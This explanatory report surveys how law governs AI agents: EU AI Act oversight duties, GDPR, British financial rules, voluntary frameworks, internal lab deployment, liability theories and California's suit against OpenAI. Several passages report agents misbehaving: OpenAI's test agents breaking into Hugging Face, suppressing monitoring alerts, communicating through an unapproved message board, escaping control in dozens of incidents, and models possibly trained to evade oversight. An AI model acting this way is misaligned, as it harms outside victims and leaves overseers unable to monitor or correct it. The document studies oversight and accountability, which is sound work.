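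### Does Article 14 require the impossible?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes that overseers can follow what the system is doing as it happens, and that somebody can halt the system or reverse its actions. They argue that both assumptions often fail for agents. A stop mechanism triggered by certain events works only if the designers predicted those events, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which no longer exists once the agent has sent an email.

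They also see a gap between the two articles. A provider can meet its duty by specifying oversight measures for the deployer, but on their reading nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry them out. The deployer's duty to follow instructions may not extend to setting up a complex oversight system, and its duty to monitor requires only watching the system and suspending use if risks arise. If they are right, a provider could specify an approval gate for every outgoing email, and the sales company could lawfully leave it switched off.

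The wording of Article 26 supports a different reading, that deployers must implement the human oversight measures the provider specifies. As reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, the text requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system as instructed. It also leaves them free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", a clause that makes little sense unless deployers are supposed to implement those measures. But the duty is only implied, so a company could still dispute how far it goes, and courts can't settle the question until the duties apply.

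The best reply to the larger objection comes from Nannini and colleagues. Article 14 requires people to be able to intervene only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't demand approval of every step. The provider first works out how much risk would remain without a check:

- If the remaining risk is acceptable, people can review the action afterwards.
- If the action is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or basic rights is unacceptable, somebody must be able to intervene before it takes effect.

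People can oversee an agent this way without inspecting its internal reasoning. Nannini and colleagues argue that the controls have to be outside the model, because training may have taught it to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. When an action needs approval, the software can pause only the steps that depend on that approval and let the rest of the job continue.

This answers much of the complaint about reversibility, since an action stopped in advance doesn't need to be reversed. It is less convincing about legibility, because someone still has to judge each action the software holds, and people approve many harmful requests even when they have the relevant facts. Nannini and colleagues want the software to decide, for each action, which person has authority over it and how closely that person must review it. They concede that no existing system does this. They also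 cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

### Agents that change after approval

The Act's checks mostly take place before a system goes on sale, but an agent can change afterwards. A "substantial modification" that the provider didn't plan for requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Choosing among tools that the provider documented and tested is normal operation. Updating the model's weights based on what happens in use may count as a modification if the original assessment didn't cover it. The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent develops new behavior through its memory or finds new ways to combine its tools.

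Suppose the sales agent keeps notes from one quarter to the next. The manager once complained that a report was too long, and three quarters later the agent leaves out every small customer. The provider can't tell whether this is chance variation or a lasting change unless it can reconstruct the agent's memory, tools and rules at the time. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving all three at regular intervals, comparing the agent's behaviour with what the provider originally tested, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a set limit.

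Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Gardhouse and colleagues also find agents that the Act's oversight model doesn't fit, but they see this as a weakness in the law. Nannini and colleagues instead read the Act as barring companies from selling an agent with untraceable drift for screening job applicants or scoring credit. That would be a strong protection if regulators enforced it. But they wrote in April 2026, when they expected the high-risk rules to apply that August, and providers now have much longer to comply.

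Enforcement may be difficult. National authorities will supervise high-risk systems, but the European Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company made both the agent and its model. These authorities can demand documents, order a product off the market and impose fines. Providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system, but that link is hard to establish when the harm came from a mixture of model, tools and settings. Individuals also have no right to sue under the Act.

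### Data protection law applies now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the sales company's use of its customers' data. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is its "controller", and has to show that it handles the data lawfully. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is a decision about how to use the data, so the controller is responsible for what the agent then does. Four European data protection authorities took this view when they held Clearview AI responsible for software that had automatically collected more than three billion images of faces.

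Spain's authority applied the same principle to agents in 71 pages of guidance in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that it wants an agent's memory kept separate for different users and purposes, with strict limits on how long the agent keeps it. It also adopts a rule of thumb from security engineering. Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of these things at once:

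1. process material from untrusted sources
2. access sensitive data
3. take actions that affect people

The sales agent does all three if it reads notes that customers can edit, opens their accounts and sends email. The company could put a person in charge of the email, or it could remove one of the three, for instance by hiding the notes from the agent. Removing one looks safer because reviewers often approve harmful requests. The guidance is one regulator's interpretation of the GDPR, but the GDPR itself is binding.

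An agent that isn't high-risk and isn't part of a physical product probably falls outside the EU's general product-safety rules, according to Nannini and colleagues. A separate cybersecurity law may require its maker to protect it against attackers, but that law doesn't require the agent to be safe when nobody is attacking it. If such an agent deletes a customer's files by mistake, the harm could fall outside both sets of rules.

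### British financial regulation

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so regulators apply the rules of each sector. In finance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets outcomes that firms must achieve, and some senior managers are personally responsible for achieving them. This seems to avoid the difficulties with agents, because whether a firm treated its customers fairly doesn't depend on who or what made the decision.

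Reed and colleagues find that the duty is less strict in practice. Regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed their guidance, and even good internal controls can only reduce risk. The resulting standard is roughly "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but short of a guarantee. Earlier FCA documents suggested that the regulator wouldn't accept an AI's autonomy as an excuse. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, leaves the question to future liability reform. It warns of a "potential gap" in which the regulator can't identify who was responsible for an AI's decision.

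The Mills Review is not binding, though its recommendations may become rules. It recommends that the FCA use its own AI agents to supervise firms and look for problems that affect many firms at once. The review also says that regulators and consumers need to know what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result.

British data protection guidance is further behind. When Reed and colleagues reviewed the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI in July 2026, it covered only systems from before generative AI. All the British regulators they studied had not yet gone beyond research papers or consultations on autonomous systems.

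### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access before using it, keep named people accountable, add technical controls, and teach users what the agent can and can't do. It fits the evidence on approval fairly well, since it puts limits first and recommends human checks at significant points rather than at every step. The framework is voluntary, but existing Singaporean law still applies to whatever a company's agent does.

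The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

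| Rules | Do they bind? | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, model duties | Yes, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice for those models | No | Model providers that sign it |
| GDPR | Yes | Organisations that control personal data |
| FCA principles | Yes | Authorised financial firms and some of their managers |
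| Mills Review | No | It advises the FCA |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that use agents |
| White House accord | No | Companies that sign it |

### Agents used inside the laboratories

Most of these rules concern products that somebody sells or uses on the public. But laboratories also use their most capable agents internally, sometimes long before release. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this can be riskier because a laboratory may run models without the usual safeguards and let them change the laboratory's own code and start training runs for the next model. Outsiders also see much less, because no customers can complain and no researchers are testing a public product.

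They compared four sets of rules as these stood in January 2026:

| | Does it cover internal use? | What must the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use, except for systems made and used solely for scientific research | A general safety framework, and serious incidents. Detailed model reports come only when a model goes on the market. |
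| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively", a key term for when duties start, has no definition | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term, and only within New York | Quarterly summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal AI risk evaluation bill, 2025 | Enforcement applies only to systems released outside the company | Code, data and model weights if regulators request them |

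The California and New York laws address internal use more directly than the EU's. But Kwon and Casper note that neither provides for independent verification, so the regulator has to rely on what the company tells it. California protects employees who report problems, which might help. New York requires developers to register, so the state at least knows which companies to ask.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of these rules. A quarterly summary would have come far too late, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't help until a company knows it has something to report. The public learned of the break-in partly because the victim was another company, which noticed and announced it. Had the agents damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

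Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Laboratories change their internal agents constantly, so a report on every change would be useless. An inspector who could read logs and ask questions could follow those changes without waiting for a report. The White House accord's auditors might do some of this if the companies let them examine internal systems, but no law would stop a company from limiting what they see.

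### Tool, employee or defective product?

Suppose the sales agent emails customer accounts to a mailing list that includes an outside consultant, and a customer loses business as a result. She could argue for the company's responsibility in several ways, and the agent's autonomy matters differently in each. Laws vary between countries, but in outline:

| The law treats the agent as | The court asks | Who might have to pay |
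|---|---|---|
| A tool | Could the company have foreseen the harm, and did it take reasonable precautions? | The sales company, if it was careless |
| An employee | Would this have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it? | The sales company, even if it was careful |
| A product | Was the software less safe than people are entitled to expect? | The maker, even if it was careful |

The tool analogy depends most on foreseeability. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works. The customer has a good answer to this argument here, because the general danger was obvious and checking the addresses would have taken very little effort. Her case would be harder if the agent had caused harm in a way no one had thought of.

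The employee analogy is stricter, since an employer is generally liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work. But applying it requires a standard for the agent's conduct. It is harder for a court to decide what a reasonable agent would have known about the mailing list than what a reasonable employee would have known. Using the human standard would mean judging software by the habits of people, who work quite differently.

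Product liability doesn't require proof of fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, explicitly covers software. Nannini and colleagues think that failing the AI Act's accuracy requirements would be strong evidence of a defect. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for lost business or a breach of privacy alone, so the customer would do better to rely on data protection law.

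Contracts raise a different problem, because the other party may have relied on what the agent agreed to. Reed and colleagues mention a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, that countries can choose to adopt. Under this law, the user of an automated system is responsible for the deals the system makes, unless the other party knew or should have known that it was acting in a way its user didn't intend. Most customers of an AI-run shop could therefore keep what they bought, but someone who talked the agent into selling metal cubes for a fraction of their value might not be able to.

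### Responsibility along the supply chain

The sales company may reply that the mistake began with its suppliers. Perhaps the developer knew that the model tends to treat mailing lists as reliable, and the firm that adapted it for sales teams removed a warning to save time. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation puts too much responsibility on the final user, who often can't discover or control what suppliers did. They would keep the user primarily responsible but share some responsibility among suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

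This is fairer than blaming only the last company in the supply chain, but it could leave the customer worse off. She would have to find three companies instead of one and show what each knew, while the companies hold most of the evidence. A simple solution is to let her recover the whole loss from the sales company, which can then try to recover a share from its suppliers. That keeps the dispute over who in the supply chain is responsible among the businesses that have the contracts and logs.

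Liability works only if somebody can pay. Nannini and colleagues cite research finding that traditional insurers are withdrawing from AI through broad exclusions, while specialist insurers cover only narrow and predictable risks. A small company whose agent causes a large loss may have no insurance, and its supplier's contract may limit what the supplier will pay.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

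California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the whole supply chain, so neither the sales company nor the model's developer could use that argument.

The rule doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame. The sales company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the list on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have known the list included a consultant. A judge would then have to decide whether the company should have checked.

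AB 316 therefore doesn't solve the hardest problem: if an agent finds a truly new way to cause harm, a careful company may still escape liability and the victim may get nothing. But it does prevent companies from using an agent's autonomy as an excuse in itself. Allowing that excuse would have rewarded companies for supervising their agents less.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

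California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

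OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the Hugging Face hack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state doesn't need to show what the agents intended, or even why they attacked, because its case is about OpenAI's own decisions, including how it ran its tests and what it told the public. To argue that the harm was foreseeable, the state can point to things OpenAI has acknowledged, such as the agents' message board that staff found in June and decided not to shut down. OpenAI could answer that seeing agents leave messages in a software store didn't make it foreseeable that they would break into another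 company. The court's answer could influence how precisely a developer must foresee an agent's misconduct before it has to act.

The penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

A court might count violations differently. The state's other demands matter more. It wants binding orders to change how OpenAI works, repayment of any money the company obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

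The suit also bears on Reed and colleagues' worry that the law gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Part of the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other laboratories might conclude that it is safer to publish less. But the state also faults OpenAI for monitoring too little and disclosing too few incidents, so a company that avoided looking for problems could face the same kind of claim. The incentive will depend on whether courts punish companies more heavily for the problems they disclose or for failing to monitor and disclose.

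### Would the proposed reforms work?

Reed and colleagues propose, among other changes to regulation, bringing AI suppliers within the rules that govern their customers. The FCA already does this indirectly, by requiring firms that outsource computing to make suppliers disclose important developments and cooperate with the regulator. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. This indirect approach might work for banks, which are valuable customers and have a powerful regulator. The sales company has neither advantage, and a large AI developer has little reason to negotiate with it.

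Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier then has to test how it would cope with disruption and assess itself every year. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The scheme is designed to keep the financial system stable, though, so it wouldn't necessarily help one customer whose agent made a bad decision. Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that suppliers would face overlapping and contradictory rules if every country and sector did the same.

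The proposal to hold agents to the standard of human performance has a counterpart in British law, which requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. One advantage of a human standard is that experts and judges know what competent work looks like. The Hugging Face case is easy to judge by this standard, because no competent security tester would break into another company to pass a test.

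Holding an agent to a human employee's error rate protects people less when the agent does far more work than a person could. Suppose an analyst sends 100 reports a year and one goes to the wrong person. An agent that sends 10,000 reports a year and errs half as often meets the standard, yet it causes 50 leaks instead of one. Copies of the same agent at many companies may also make the same mistake on the same day, which a comparison with one employee doesn't capture. Regulators could add a limit on total harm or require lower error rates from agents that work at larger scale.

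Reed and colleagues also want oversight while agents are working, with automated supervision, live access to logs, clear routes for raising an alarm, and possibly authority to suspend the system. The alarm routes and the authority to suspend matter most. OpenAI's staff decided in June to let the tests continue, and more data wouldn't have changed that decision, but a rule requiring them to stop any agents that communicate through an unapproved channel might have. Supervision by AI also has the weaknesses of other AI monitors.

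Finally, they suggest that regulators should rely more on firms to devise their own safeguards, because regulators often know less about the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for giving companies similar freedom, since its standards and code let providers decide which measures are appropriate. The two positions are compatible if firms choose the safeguards and someone else checks that they work. For the sales agent, the company might block outside addresses or hold each email for ten minutes, and an inspector could then try to get a customer's account past that safeguard.
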